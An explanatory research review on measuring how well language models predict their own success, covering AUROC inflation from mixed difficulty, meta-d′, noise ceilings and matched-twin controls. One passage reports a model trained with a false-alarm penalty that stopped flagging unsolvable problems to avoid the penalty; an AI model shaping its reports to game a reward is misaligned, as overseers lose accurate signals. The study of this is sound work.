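The model is overconfident by 23 points. Its predicted success rate is still above 50% at seven digits, so its predicted boundary is beyond that, while the measured boundary is near 5.4 digits. Someone who trusted these predictions would let the model attempt the six- and seven-digit problems, and seven out of eight answers would be wrong.

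Its AUROC, however, is 0.95. The 155 successes and 85 failures make 13,175 pairs of one success and one failure, and the success has the higher prediction in 95% of them, counting ties as half. Among problems of the same length, though, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.50 at each of the four lengths that have both successes and failures.

Both figures are correct. Only 745 of the 13,175 pairs (5.7%) have problems of the same length. The model can order the other pairs well just by knowing that longer multiplications are harder. A program that only counted digits would also score 0.95.

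A wide spread of difficulty therefore inflates the AUROC. The same predictions score 0.73 on five- and six-digit problems alone, 0.90 on problems with four to seven digits, and 0.95 when the two shortest lengths, where the model never fails, are added. Overconfidence also depends on the mix of problems. The model is underconfident by about 1 point on problems with two to four digits and overconfident by 60 points on those with six or seven.

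The Brier score, on which lower is better, gives yet another impression. Here it is 0.206. A model that predicted 65% for every problem would score 0.229, so by this measure the invented model is only slightly better than a constant. *How to measure metacognition* gives a standard way to split the score into three parts:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution.

Outcome variance is p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the predictions and the pass rates at each level, and resolution is the variance of those pass rates. For the example, the formula gives 0.2287 + 0.1288 − 0.1511 = 0.2064. Resolution is high, but the calibration error offsets most of it. If the model had predicted the actual pass rate at each length, it would have scored 0.078, even though it would have given every five-digit problem the same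 prediction.

### How much of an AUROC comes from difficulty

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of pair:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups,

where λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both items belong to the same group. Bulut's groups are repeated attempts at one problem, but the formula also works for problems of one length. In the multiplication example, it gives 0.057 × 0.50 + 0.943 × 0.98, or about 0.95.

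Bulut used this reasoning to re-examine programs that read a model's internal activity early in an attempt and predict whether the attempt will succeed. Published AUROCs for such programs range from 0.79 to 0.95. For comparison, Bulut scored 192,315 answers by DeepSeek-R1 using only the model's pass rate on its other attempts at the same problem. This method reached an AUROC of 0.873 without any information about the attempt itself.

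Bulut then built a close copy of one published program and tested it on mathematics problems that a smaller model had attempted 256 times each. The program's AUROC four tokens into an attempt was 0.849 over all problems, but 0.496, about chance, within the 22 problems that had enough failures to analyse, so it had mostly learned which problems were hard. A later check found some information about individual attempts, but it was small on average and came mainly from three of the 22 problems.

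Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, measured how much question difficulty contributes to the score when one model grades another. Claude Sonnet graded Claude Haiku's answers without seeing the correct ones. On factual questions, the grades had an AUROC of 0.855 over all answers and 0.735 when the researchers compared only answers to the same question. They estimate that difficulty contributed the difference of 0.12, about a third of the margin above guessing, which scores 0.5. Difficulty raises the score because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Chen and colleagues show mathematically that a grader could score above 0.5 by judging how hard each question looked, without reading any answers.

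On research mathematics, the two figures were 0.457 and 0.489. Difficulty gave the grader no advantage there, but its grades were no better than guesses. The 0.12 applies to one grader and one set of questions, so a tester can't simply subtract it from a model's AUROC for predicting its own success.

Pooling results from different benchmarks or models can have the same effect. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) examines programs that estimate how hard a task will be. It reports that giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark gave an AUROC of 0.806, although this method can't rank tasks within a benchmark. Assigning the same difficulty to all tasks still gave 0.715, presumably because the results came from models of different ability and the stronger ones succeeded more often.

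### Scoring within levels

The most direct remedy is to compute the AUROC separately at each difficulty level and average the results. Comparing attempts at a single problem, as Bulut did, would be too strict for advance predictions. A model can't predict which attempts at the same problem will be lucky, so even the best possible predictor would score 0.5. It could score higher among five-digit problems if some of them are easier for the model than others.

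AUROC is unreliable at levels with few successes or few failures. The seven-digit level in the example has one success, so its AUROC depends entirely on that problem. Weighting each level by its number of success–failure pairs reduces that problem's influence, because the five- and six-digit levels then get 85% of the weight. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) instead gives every question equal weight and leaves out questions with only right or only wrong answers. It also reports an index of how often a model's certainty puts two questions in the same order as their measured accuracy. If this index were applied to lengths instead of questions, the invented model would score 1, the maximum, while its AUROC within lengths would be 0.50.

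The tester can also concentrate the held-out items near the boundary, where difficulty varies less and each level has many successes and many failures. The tester should then exclude the very easy and very hard items from the main AUROC.

Comparing attempts at the same task does make sense when the agent has already started working. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state its chance of eventual success at every step of household tasks in a text-based game. Before training, the AUROC of its predictions over the first three steps was 0.825 between different tasks and 0.606 between attempts at the same task. Four versions of the training raised the between-task AUROC to between 0.85 and 0.90, although only one of these gains was statistically significant. None detectably improved the within-task AUROC, but that measurement is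 imprecise because at most 20 tasks had both a successful and a failed attempt. In a second game, training did improve the within-task AUROC in the early steps.

The number of steps taken was another misleading cue. Failed attempts tended to run longer, so over whole attempts, a score that fell by one at each step predicted success as well as or better than the confidence of every trained agent. Over the first three steps, that score was no better than guessing.

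### Reporting level and order separately

A model can improve its calibration a great deal just by learning its average success rate. In Hathidara's experiment, the agent's average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, much closer to the 5.7% of steps that belonged to successful attempts. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to at most 0.12. Hathidara notes that much of this gain came from learning the base rate.

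An AUROC above 0.5 can also make a model's predictions seem more useful than they are. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.68 for models that gave nearly every answer the highest confidence. The scores were above 0.5 only because of the 3% to 13% of answers with lower ratings. A tester should therefore report how widely the predictions vary, as well as their level and order.

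The share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct is the easiest score to understand, but it is also one of the most misleading. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions and, in separate conversations, whether they knew the answers. The AUROCs and the rates of saying yes in this table follow from their published figures.

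| Model | Correct yes-or-no predictions | Said yes when right | Said yes when wrong | Type 2 d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.7% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.2 | 84.7% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.9% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 | 0.66 |

Gemini made the most correct predictions, but it said yes to nearly everything and was right about 93% of the factual questions. A model that always said yes would have done slightly better. Claude made the fewest correct predictions, but its replies revealed more about which questions it would get wrong.

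Type 2 d′ is a score from signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to measure how well people tell things apart. GPT 5.2 and Claude score almost the same on it, although their AUROCs differ. This near-tie depends on an assumption about how confidence is distributed.

### d′, meta-d′ and their ratio

Suppose a model sees multiplications with proposed products and has to say whether each product is right. It accepts 84% of the right products and 16% of the wrong ones. The theory assumes that each product gives the model an internal signal of varying strength. The signals for right and wrong products form two bell curves of equal width, and the model accepts a product when the signal exceeds a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations, is

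d′ = z(share of right products accepted) − z(share of wrong products accepted).

The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%, so here d′ is about 2. A model that accepted more products of both kinds could have the same d′, because d′ measures how well a model tells the two kinds apart, separately from its general tendency to say yes.

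Suppose the model also rates its confidence in each decision. An ideal self-monitor would base its confidence on the same signal and be most confident when the signal was furthest from the threshold. For any given d′, the theory predicts how well its confidence would separate right decisions from wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal self-monitor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If the model's meta-d′ is 1.4 and its d′ is 2, the ratio is 0.7, which *How to measure metacognition* interprets as the model losing 30% of the available evidence when judging its confidence.

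The ratio is useful because the AUROC of confidence ratings tends to rise with skill at the task. At the extreme, a model that guesses every answer succeeds only by chance, and no amount of self-monitoring could predict which guesses will be right. Two models can therefore differ in AUROC just because one is better at the task.

Type 2 d′ is a simpler score that applies the d′ formula directly to confidence. In the study by Park and colleagues, Gemini's score is z(0.97) − z(0.88), or about 0.7. The formula assumes that confidence also forms two bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. *How to measure metacognition* calls this assumption highly problematic and recommends meta-d′ or the AUROC instead. The AUROCs in the table above don't settle the comparison between GPT 5.2 and Claude either, because with yes-or-no replies the AUROC depends on a model's tendency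 to answer yes. Stated probabilities would allow a fuller comparison.

Meta-d′ requires a task with two choices, signals that follow the assumed curves, and roughly constant difficulty. It also describes confidence in a decision already made. A typical test of whether a model can predict its own success at multiplication meets few of these conditions, because it has free-form answers and several levels of difficulty, and the model makes its predictions before it answers.

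### Mixed difficulty in experiments with people

Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, studied what happens when difficulty isn't constant. They begin with the extreme case of a visual test in which half the images are invisible and half are obvious. Every participant would get 50% of the invisible images right by guessing and 100% of the obvious ones, for a total of 75%. Every participant would also give low confidence to the invisible images and high confidence to the obvious ones, and so would appear to have excellent metacognition.

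They then reanalysed an experiment in which 31 people judged which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast, and rated their confidence. The original experimenters had adjusted the contrast throughout to keep accuracy near 71%. For each participant, Rahnev and Fleming compared the trials at the most common contrast, those trials plus the ones at the two neighbouring contrasts, and all 500 trials.

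Participants did the task about equally well in all three sets, but their metacognition appeared to improve as the range of contrasts widened. The AUROC rose by 0.034 and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ by 0.178 between the first set and the last. Three other measures also rose, and the increases tended to be larger for participants who had seen more varied contrasts. The effect remained after the researchers equalised the number of trials.

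The increase in the ratio would raise a score of 0.70 to 0.88. It came from trials deliberately kept near one level of accuracy, so scores could be inflated much more on a test whose tasks range from certain success to certain failure. Rahnev and Fleming recommend using a single level of difficulty, or scoring each level separately and averaging the scores, as with the multiplication problems.

### Attempts to separate metacognition from ability

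In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (AAAI 2025), Wang, Wu and colleagues applied the ratio to language models using two-choice tasks. They took multiple-choice questions from eight datasets, paired each correct option with each wrong one, in both orders, and recorded the model's choice and confidence. They estimated the model's ability, d, from its choices, then calculated d*, the ability that would have produced the same results if the model's accuracy had always risen with its confidence. Their score is d*/d.

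When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for its confidence directly, it scored between 0.319 and 0.328 on all eight datasets, which ranged from school mathematics to business ethics. The standard deviation across datasets was about 1% of the average, compared with 73% for the AUROC. They take this stability as evidence that they had separated metacognition from ability.

Stability across datasets is weak evidence that the scoring method is valid. A faulty method that gave every dataset the same score would be even more stable, and a model's self-knowledge may differ between subjects. The variation is also surprisingly small, because such ratios usually vary more than this by chance unless the datasets are very large.

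The scores depended heavily on how confidence was measured. GPT-4 scored 0.36 when asked for its confidence directly and 0.72 when the researchers inferred confidence from how often it gave the same answer. The second score reflects the consistency of GPT-4's answers more than what it can report about itself.

*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the ratio can change a conclusion. It tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium on three two-choice tasks: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each estimate used 10,000 or 20,000 sentences. The ratios were all reliably below 1, ranging from about 0.65 to 0.90.

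Across models and tasks, the AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with d′, so it largely reflected how well the models did the tasks. Mistral had a lower AUROC on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on the positive-or-negative task, but a higher ratio. The sentences probably still varied in difficulty, so the ratios may be somewhat inflated for the reason that Rahnev and Fleming describe.

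In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) argues against using the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ for open-ended questions. If a researcher treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two choices, both values come from the same table of results, and their ratio is always close to 1. Cacioli instead proposes a measure from information theory, which divides the information that confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. It ranges from 0, when confidence reveals nothing about correctness, to 1, when it reveals everything. Four small models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on factual questions, with the probability of the model's own answer used as its confidence. The measure ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

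This alternative doesn't remove the effect of mixed difficulty. The invented multiplication predictions would score about 0.62, the same as predictions based only on the number of digits. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures used with people and found none of them perfect. Many depended strongly on task performance, and most gave inconsistent results when people retook the test. For a graded family of tasks, keeping difficulty constant and using a simple score is usually safer than relying on a more complicated score to correct for differences in difficulty.

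### Noise and the best possible score

A pass rate measured from a few attempts is partly luck. A model with an even chance of success on each attempt has a 0.31 probability of succeeding at least three times out of four. Even predictions equal to the model's true chances of success couldn't match such measured rates perfectly.

The highest correlation that this perfect predictor could expect is

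√(V / (V + N)),

where V is the variance of the true pass rates and N is the average variance due to chance. For a pass rate p measured from n attempts, the chance variance is p(1 − p)/n. The formula applies to n attempts at one problem, or to single attempts at n different problems of one level.

Suppose the true pass rates are spread evenly between 20% and 80%. V is then 0.03, and N is 0.22/n.

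| Attempts behind each pass rate | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.76 |
| 40 | 0.92 |

A correlation of 0.3 would therefore be close to the maximum with one attempt per problem, but poor with 40. Across all six lengths in the multiplication example, the true pass rates differ so much that a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation of about 0.94 with only four problems per length. Items concentrated near the boundary need more attempts each, because their true pass rates differ less and chance matters more.

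The AUROC has a ceiling too. With pass rates spread evenly between 20% and 80%, a perfect predictor would score only 0.70 on single attempts, because the model would sometimes fail a problem it had an 80% chance of solving and solve one it had a 20% chance of solving. If every five-digit problem had exactly the same chance of success, the ceiling at that level would be 0.50. The invented model's 0.50 within levels might therefore mean that it missed real differences between problems, or that there were none.

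Grading errors can do more harm than random noise if they affect some models more than others. In earlier versions of his study of free answers, Cacioli used an automatic scorer that often rejected correct answers contained in longer sentences. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected the scorer, Mistral fell from first to third of four models on his information measure, and his finding that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence no longer held. More attempts wouldn't have exposed the error, because the scorer would have kept rejecting correct answers in the same way.

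A tester can estimate the ceiling from repeated attempts. Suppose the model attempts each problem 20 times, and the tester splits the attempts at random into two sets of ten. If the two sets of pass rates have a correlation of 0.58, the highest expected correlation between perfect predictions and either set is the square root of 0.58, or 0.76. A model whose predictions reach 0.60 would then be 0.16 below the maximum, rather than the 0.40 it would be if the maximum were 1. If the two sets barely correlate, either the problems at that level hardly differ in difficulty for the model, or the tester needs more attempts to detect the differences.

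## Controls that look alike but differ in difficulty

Scoring predictions within one difficulty level stops a model from earning credit just by counting digits. Problems of the same length still differ in other visible ways, such as how many zeros they contain, which a model can use instead. A surface-matched control, an item that looks like another but is harder or easier for the model, removes such cues in advance.

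Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance of success on one twin and 30% on the other, and its measured pass rate is also higher on the first. Length, topic and the size of the numbers can't explain the difference between the predictions, because they are the same in both twins. If the model predicts 80% for both, it has missed a difference that affects its success. The dolphin experiment lacked this kind of control, so Natua could have skipped the hard tones just because of their pitch.

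### Building a pair

Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, generated 200 pairs of word problems that look alike but differ in difficulty. In the easy version of one pair, Ravi starts with 242 stickers, gives away 63, receives 78 more and loses 80. In the hard version, he gives away 7 boxes of 9, receives 6 sets of 13 and loses 8 bags of 10. The products are 63, 78 and 80, so both versions end with 177 stickers. The story and the order of events are also the same, and the hard version only adds three multiplications. Five small models averaged 85.0% accuracy on the easy versions and 68.1% on the hard ones.

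The researchers made these pairs for another purpose and didn't ask the models to predict their success. A test of self-prediction would need a closer match. The hard version has 37 words and seven numbers, while the easy one has 26 words and four numbers, so a model could pick out the hard one by its length. Here is a tighter pair:

- **Easy:** Ravi has 242 stickers. He gives away 7 boxes holding 84 stickers in total and receives 6 sets holding 78 stickers in total. How many stickers does he have now?
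- **Hard:** Ravi has 242 stickers. He gives away 7 boxes holding 12 stickers in each and receives 6 sets holding 13 stickers in each. How many stickers does he have now?

Both answers are 236. The versions have the same number of words and digits, and differ only in two numbers and in whether they say "in total" or "in each". Recent models would solve both, so a tester would add boxes and sets to both versions until the model often failed the hard one.

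With a template like this, the tester can proceed as follows.

1. List what a model could read from the question without solving it, such as its length, topic, wording and number of digits.
2. Change something that adds work but leaves those features alone.
3. Have the model attempt both versions of many pairs, and check that its pass rates clearly differ.
4. Generate new pairs and ask for a prediction on each version in a separate conversation, so that the model can't compare the two.
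5. Have the model attempt the new pairs, and compare the gap between its predictions with the gap between its pass rates.

If the pass rates are 90% and 30% and the average predictions are 85% and 70%, the predictions reflect 15 of the 60 points.

Gupta and colleagues also made pairs whose words match exactly. They put ten word problems in one prompt and asked the model to answer one of them. In one version, the sentences of each problem stayed together and in order. In the other, the researchers mixed the sentences of all ten problems, and average accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. Prompt length did not distinguish the two versions (AUROC 0.50), but it perfectly separated another set of pairs in which the harder prompt contained more problems (AUROC 1.00). Calculating the AUROC for each surface feature is a quick way to check how well the pairs match.

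### Changing the surface and keeping the difficulty

The reverse control changes how a problem looks but not its difficulty. A tester could ask for 6,204 × 8,713 directly, or ask how many bolts are in 6,204 crates of 8,713 bolts each. If the model solves both versions equally often, its predictions for them should also be equal. A large gap between the predictions would mean that the wording affects them without affecting the model's success.

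*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) describes a test of this kind on science and technology problems that models had predicted they could solve. After the researchers altered the problems, the models' predictions were inconsistent more than 45% of the time. However, an altered problem can be harder, so a changed prediction is a mistake only if the model's pass rate stayed the same.

A surface change to the word problems can become a change in difficulty if it is large enough. When Gupta and colleagues surrounded a problem with 19 others that the model should ignore, the prompt became many times longer, but average accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 86.8%. This would make a good reverse control for length. With 49 other problems, accuracy fell to 75.3%, so a lower prediction would have been justified. The limit also depends on the model, since accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B fell by 10 points with only four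 extra problems.

A tester can combine both controls by making four versions of each problem. In this invented example, Model A's predictions depend only on the length of the prompt, while Model B's depend mostly on how much work the problem requires.

| Version | Pass rate of both models | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt, easy problem | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Long prompt, easy problem | 95% | 60% | 90% |
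| Short prompt, hard problem | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| Long prompt, hard problem | 30% | 60% | 40% |

Model A's predictions drop by 30 points when the prompt is longer and don't change when the problem is harder. Model B's drop by 5 points for a longer prompt and 50 for a harder problem. If the test had contained only short easy problems and long hard ones, as many benchmarks roughly do, both models would have put the problems in the right order.

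### How matched pairs go wrong

Problems matched only on digit count can still contain a visible cue to their difficulty. For example, 300,000 × 421,573 has as many digits as 384,617 × 421,573, but it takes little more than multiplying by 3. A model could tell them apart by the row of zeros, and correct predictions would then show only that it associates round numbers with easy problems. That is a sensible way to judge difficulty, but the control was supposed to remove such cues.

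Twins must differ visibly in some way, or they would be the same problem, but the tester can make sure that no single difference reliably signals an easy problem. For example, (300,000 + 84,617) × 421,573 contains the same round number but is no easier than the random problem. In the sticker problems, the tester could add a sentence saying that each sticker cost a penny, so that "each" also appears in easy versions. Using several kinds of twins also helps, because a model is less likely to have a ready-made rule for all of them.

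**The control that looks easy isn't easy for the model.** A tester might treat the last digit of a product as easy and the first digit as hard. The last digit of 592 × 392 depends only on 2 × 2, but the first digit of a product can depend on the whole calculation. For example, it changes from 9 to 1 between 316 × 316 = 99,856 and 317 × 317 = 100,489.

In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily*, Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2024) found the opposite pattern in small models of the time, which wrote the product without showing working. They measured confidence by running each model many times with random parts of its network switched off. When multiplying two five-digit numbers, Llama 2 13B gave the correct first digit an average confidence of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. For Mistral 7B, the figures were 0.99 and 0.22. The researchers suggest that the models found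 the first digit by rounding. Treating 592 × 392 as 600 × 400 gives 240,000, which has the same first digit as the correct answer, 232,064.

The averages come from only ten problems for each combination of lengths. The models also had to write the whole product, and on 592 × 392, the Llama models most often stopped before the sixth digit. They might have done better if asked only for the last digit. Even so, a tester who assumed the last digit was easy would have marked correct predictions of failure as mistakes.

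The same thing happened in a set of analogy puzzles by Gupta and colleagues, which asked models to infer a rule for changing a string of letters. The rule added symbols around the letters in the easy version and shifted each letter along the alphabet in the hard one. Qwen3 14B solved 91% of the easy puzzles, but Qwen3 8B solved 22% and Llama 3.1 8B solved 4%. All five models solved at most 2% of the hard puzzles, so Llama's success rate barely differed between the two versions, which left it almost no difference to predict.

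If digit count is what makes multiplication hard, matching on it removes the main thing the model could have predicted. Suppose a tester also matches two sets of six-digit problems on zeros, carries and size, until the model passes 24% of one set and 21% of the other. If the sets are equally large, even a model that knew both pass rates exactly would have an expected AUROC of only 0.52, so a score near 0.5 would be almost no evidence about its self-knowledge. With pass rates of 95% and 22.5%, a model that knew both rates would have an expected AUROC of 0.87, and a score near 0.5 would be strong evidence that the model lacks this knowledge. A null result is therefore hard to interpret without the measured gap in pass rates between the two sets.

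**A gap in pass rates can come from luck.** In the earlier example, a model solved 27 of 40 five-digit problems. Suppose it had a 67.5% chance of solving each one. A tester who paired solved problems with failed ones would see a 100-point gap, but both groups would have an expected pass rate of 67.5% in the next run. A model that predicted 67.5% for every problem would be right but would appear to have missed the gap.

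*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this drift while testing whether models have anything like the human tip-of-the-tongue experience. Six models had to name words from dictionary-style definitions. The study selected words that a model had failed to produce in 21 attempts. In 20 further attempts with the same prompt, the models produced 11.2% of the selected English words and 4.5% of the Chinese ones at least once. If models can produce some words after 21 failures, problems selected after a single failure will drift much more. To avoid this, the tester should use one set of attempts to choose the pairs and a separate set to measure the gap.

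The study also contains a promising pair of prompts, which differ only in whether they give the first letter of the word. When the researchers added the letter, the share of selected English words that the models produced rose to 61.6%. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" 21 times to a definition of "unilateralism", but gave the right word in all 20 attempts when the prompt included the first letter, u. A tester could ask for predictions before and after giving this hint.

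### Twins that have no solution

A prompt with a wrong first letter would match the correct-letter prompt even more closely. With that hint, the models produced only 4.8% of the words. However, the prompt contradicts itself, because the intended word doesn't begin with the stated letter. A model that predicted failure might have noticed the contradiction without judging its own ability.

Unsolvable twins, like questions that nobody can answer, test whether a model spots flaws in a task rather than whether it can predict its own failures. Their appeal is that changing one number in a solvable task is often enough to make one, so the two versions can match almost perfectly.

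*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) reports on 30 pairs of mechanics problems given to 14 models. Each pair has a consistent version and a flawed version that differ in one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, and a gauge reading gives the movement of the beam's left end. The other data imply that this end lifts by 3.49 mm. The gauge reading agrees in the consistent version, but in the flawed version it shows that the end moved down by 2.84 mm.

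Two independent methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million. The models received no warning that a problem might be flawed, and ended each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or it gave no answer.

Across the 14 models, those that solved more problems tended to reject more flawed ones (rank correlation 0.70), but some strong solvers rejected few. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected only 7 of the 30 flawed problems, though it solved 19 of 25 separate problems of the same kinds. GPT-5.5 rejected 28 and solved 16.

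The models' reasons for rejecting problems are more relevant to self-prediction. gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 consistent ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections. Nearly all of their rejections were therefore judgements about the problem, while those by gpt-oss-120b were closer to statements about its own limits. A tester who read only the "cannot solve" status would count both as the same behaviour.

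A "solved" status was ambiguous too. Three recent Claude models failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of those 12, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected problem and reported it as solved. In the beam problem, Claude Fable 5.1 noted that the gauge reading was inconsistent, set it aside and calculated the lift. An engineer may want that, but a program that reads only the status would miss the warning. AI raters classified what the replies said about the flaws, and no human checked their classifications. Numerical checks did support the finding that the models had answered corrected problems.

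The wording of the prompt also mattered. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Rejections rose significantly in three of the models, but three also solved fewer of the consistent problems. Because the label and the instructions changed together, the result doesn't separate their effects.

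A better design lets the model give different replies for a flawed problem and a problem that is too hard. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer a problem, declare it unsolvable, or say that it was beyond their capabilities. For most of the puzzles, a program could verify which problems had no solution. To make an unsolvable maze, for example, the researchers blocked a junction that every route passed through, then ran a search to confirm that no route remained.

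During training, a model earned 1 point for a correct answer or for correctly declaring a problem unsolvable. It lost half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The reward for saying that a problem was beyond its capabilities was

λ × (τ − β),

where β is the share of the model's current attempts at that problem that were correct, τ is a target accuracy, and λ sets the size of the reward. With a target of 0.8, the reply earns 0.5λ if the model gets 30% of its attempts right and costs 0.2λ if it gets all of them right. The researchers raised the target towards 1 as training went on.

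The share of unsolvable problems that Qwen3 4B detected rose from 38.8% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on solvable ones rose from 43.4% to 69.4%. Neither figure measures how well the model predicts its own failures. The reply about capabilities comes closer, because its reward depends on the model's measured success. Testing this would require checking whether the model gave that reply mainly on problems it would otherwise have failed, which the reply's overall frequency doesn't show.

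The study also found that penalizing false alarms could reduce detection when training included no unsolvable problems. In a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, detection fell from 68.8% to 4.2%. The model could avoid the penalty by never calling a problem unsolvable. Training had thus changed how readily the model called problems unsolvable, so testers should measure false alarms as well as detections.

Being able to solve problems also didn't guarantee detecting unsolvable ones. Gemini 3 solved 95.0% of the recent competition mathematics problems in the test but detected only 21.2% of the unsolvable ones. These problems are less certain to be unsolvable than the blocked mazes because a language model created their flaws, though the researchers checked the test set by hand.

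### Adjusting for surface features

Building twins is hard when the tasks come from real work. A tester can instead keep the original tasks and adjust for their surface features statistically, as Ackerman did in the Delegate Game. A simple version fits this formula to the results:

log-odds of success = a + b × length + c × prediction.

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If c is clearly above zero, the model tends to succeed more often, among tasks of similar length, on the tasks where it predicted a higher chance of success. The tester can add terms for topic, number size or question format.

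The method needs no new tasks, but it controls only for the features the tester included, and it assumes a particular relationship between each feature and success. Suppose a model's pass rate stays near 100% up to four digits, then drops sharply and stays near zero, and the model bases its predictions entirely on digit count. A formula with a single straight-line term for length can't fit that drop. The model's predictions might match it better, and the tester would then misread c as evidence that the model knows something beyond digit count. Treating each digit count as a separate category avoids this error but requires enough tasks at every length.

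Adjusting for length can also remove too much. If length is the main reason some tasks are harder than others, adjustment discards most of the difference in difficulty that the model could have predicted, as matching does.

### Classifiers that see only the question

Another option is to measure how well surface features predict success, and compare that with the model's own predictions. The tester trains a simple program on some of the tasks, giving it the text of each question, or a few features of the text, and whether the model succeeded. The program then predicts the model's success on held-out tasks. If it does as well as the model's own predictions, those predictions provide no evidence of anything beyond what the question shows.

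In the invented multiplication example, the program that only counted digits scored the same as the model. This is weak evidence that the model used the same cues, because the program learned from hundreds of examples of the model's successes and failures, while the model usually saw none. Two predictors can also score the same by getting different items right. The tester can check for this by combining the two sets of predictions. If the combination does better on held-out items than the program alone, the model's predictions contain information that the program missed.

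In their word-naming study, Xia and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier that predicted whether a model would fail to name a word from its definition. They trained one simple classifier on four features of each item: how common the word was, its length, its token count, and which of two word lists it came from. They trained others on the model's internal activity as it read the definition, an approach known as probing.

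In Chinese, the four features were better predictors than the probes, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75 compared with 0.65 to 0.67. In English, the features scored 0.60 or 0.61, while the probes ranged from 0.58 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B. For the larger models, the internal activity therefore contained information that the four features lacked. That information may not have been specific to the model being tested, because the average failure rate of the five other models was an even better predictor, at 0.86 to 0.93.

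The four features in this comparison describe the missing word, which doesn't appear in the prompt. A model can't read the word's length from its definition, so these features measure the item's difficulty more than its appearance. A stricter baseline for surface cues would use only the definition.

The models' own ratings predicted naming success less well than the probes did. Before trying to name a word, each model rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Even with a prompt designed to make the models use the whole scale, these ratings had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.59. Part of the reason may be that the original question was how likely the model was to recognise the word among four options, which is much easier than naming it.

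### A check on claims of introspection

Similar controls have weakened two well-known claims about introspection, the ability to detect and report one's own internal states. *Can LLMs Introspect? A Reality Check* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) first examines experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Earlier researchers had trained a classifier on a model's internal activity to separate ethical from unethical actions. They used the classifier's output to sort short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves her, into two groups. They then showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its internal activity.

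Singh and colleagues point out that a model could do this just by recognising which actions were unethical. As a control, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The groups still reflected a pattern in the internal activity, but one no longer related to ethics. Two Llama models' accuracy fell close to what they would have achieved by always choosing the more common label.

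In another version of the experiment, the labels came from the main pattern of variation in the model's internal activity, without reference to ethics. A classifier that saw only the numerical codes for the words, before the model had processed them in context, usually predicted these labels at least as well as the model did. The classifier and the model had the same number of examples to learn from, so the comparison was reasonably fair.

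The researchers found a similar result in a study of conflicting beliefs, where a prompt might contradict the fact that Paris is the capital of France by naming Rome. The model had to predict how strongly one of the two answers dominated its internal activity. For the original belief in Llama 3 70B, a classifier that saw only "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, compared with 46% for the model itself. However, the classifier learned from 450 examples and the model from 30, and always choosing the most common label would have been right 42% of the time. The results show that the labels are partly predictable from the words alone, but this comparison is a poor measure of which predictor is better.

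An arbitrary pattern across thousands of internal values may be very hard to learn from a limited number of examples, even for a system with full access to those values. This may partly explain why the models failed the control with shuffled labels. The control still shows convincingly that the original success didn't require introspection, but it is weaker evidence that the models lack introspection. A null result from over-matched twins is weak evidence for the same reason.

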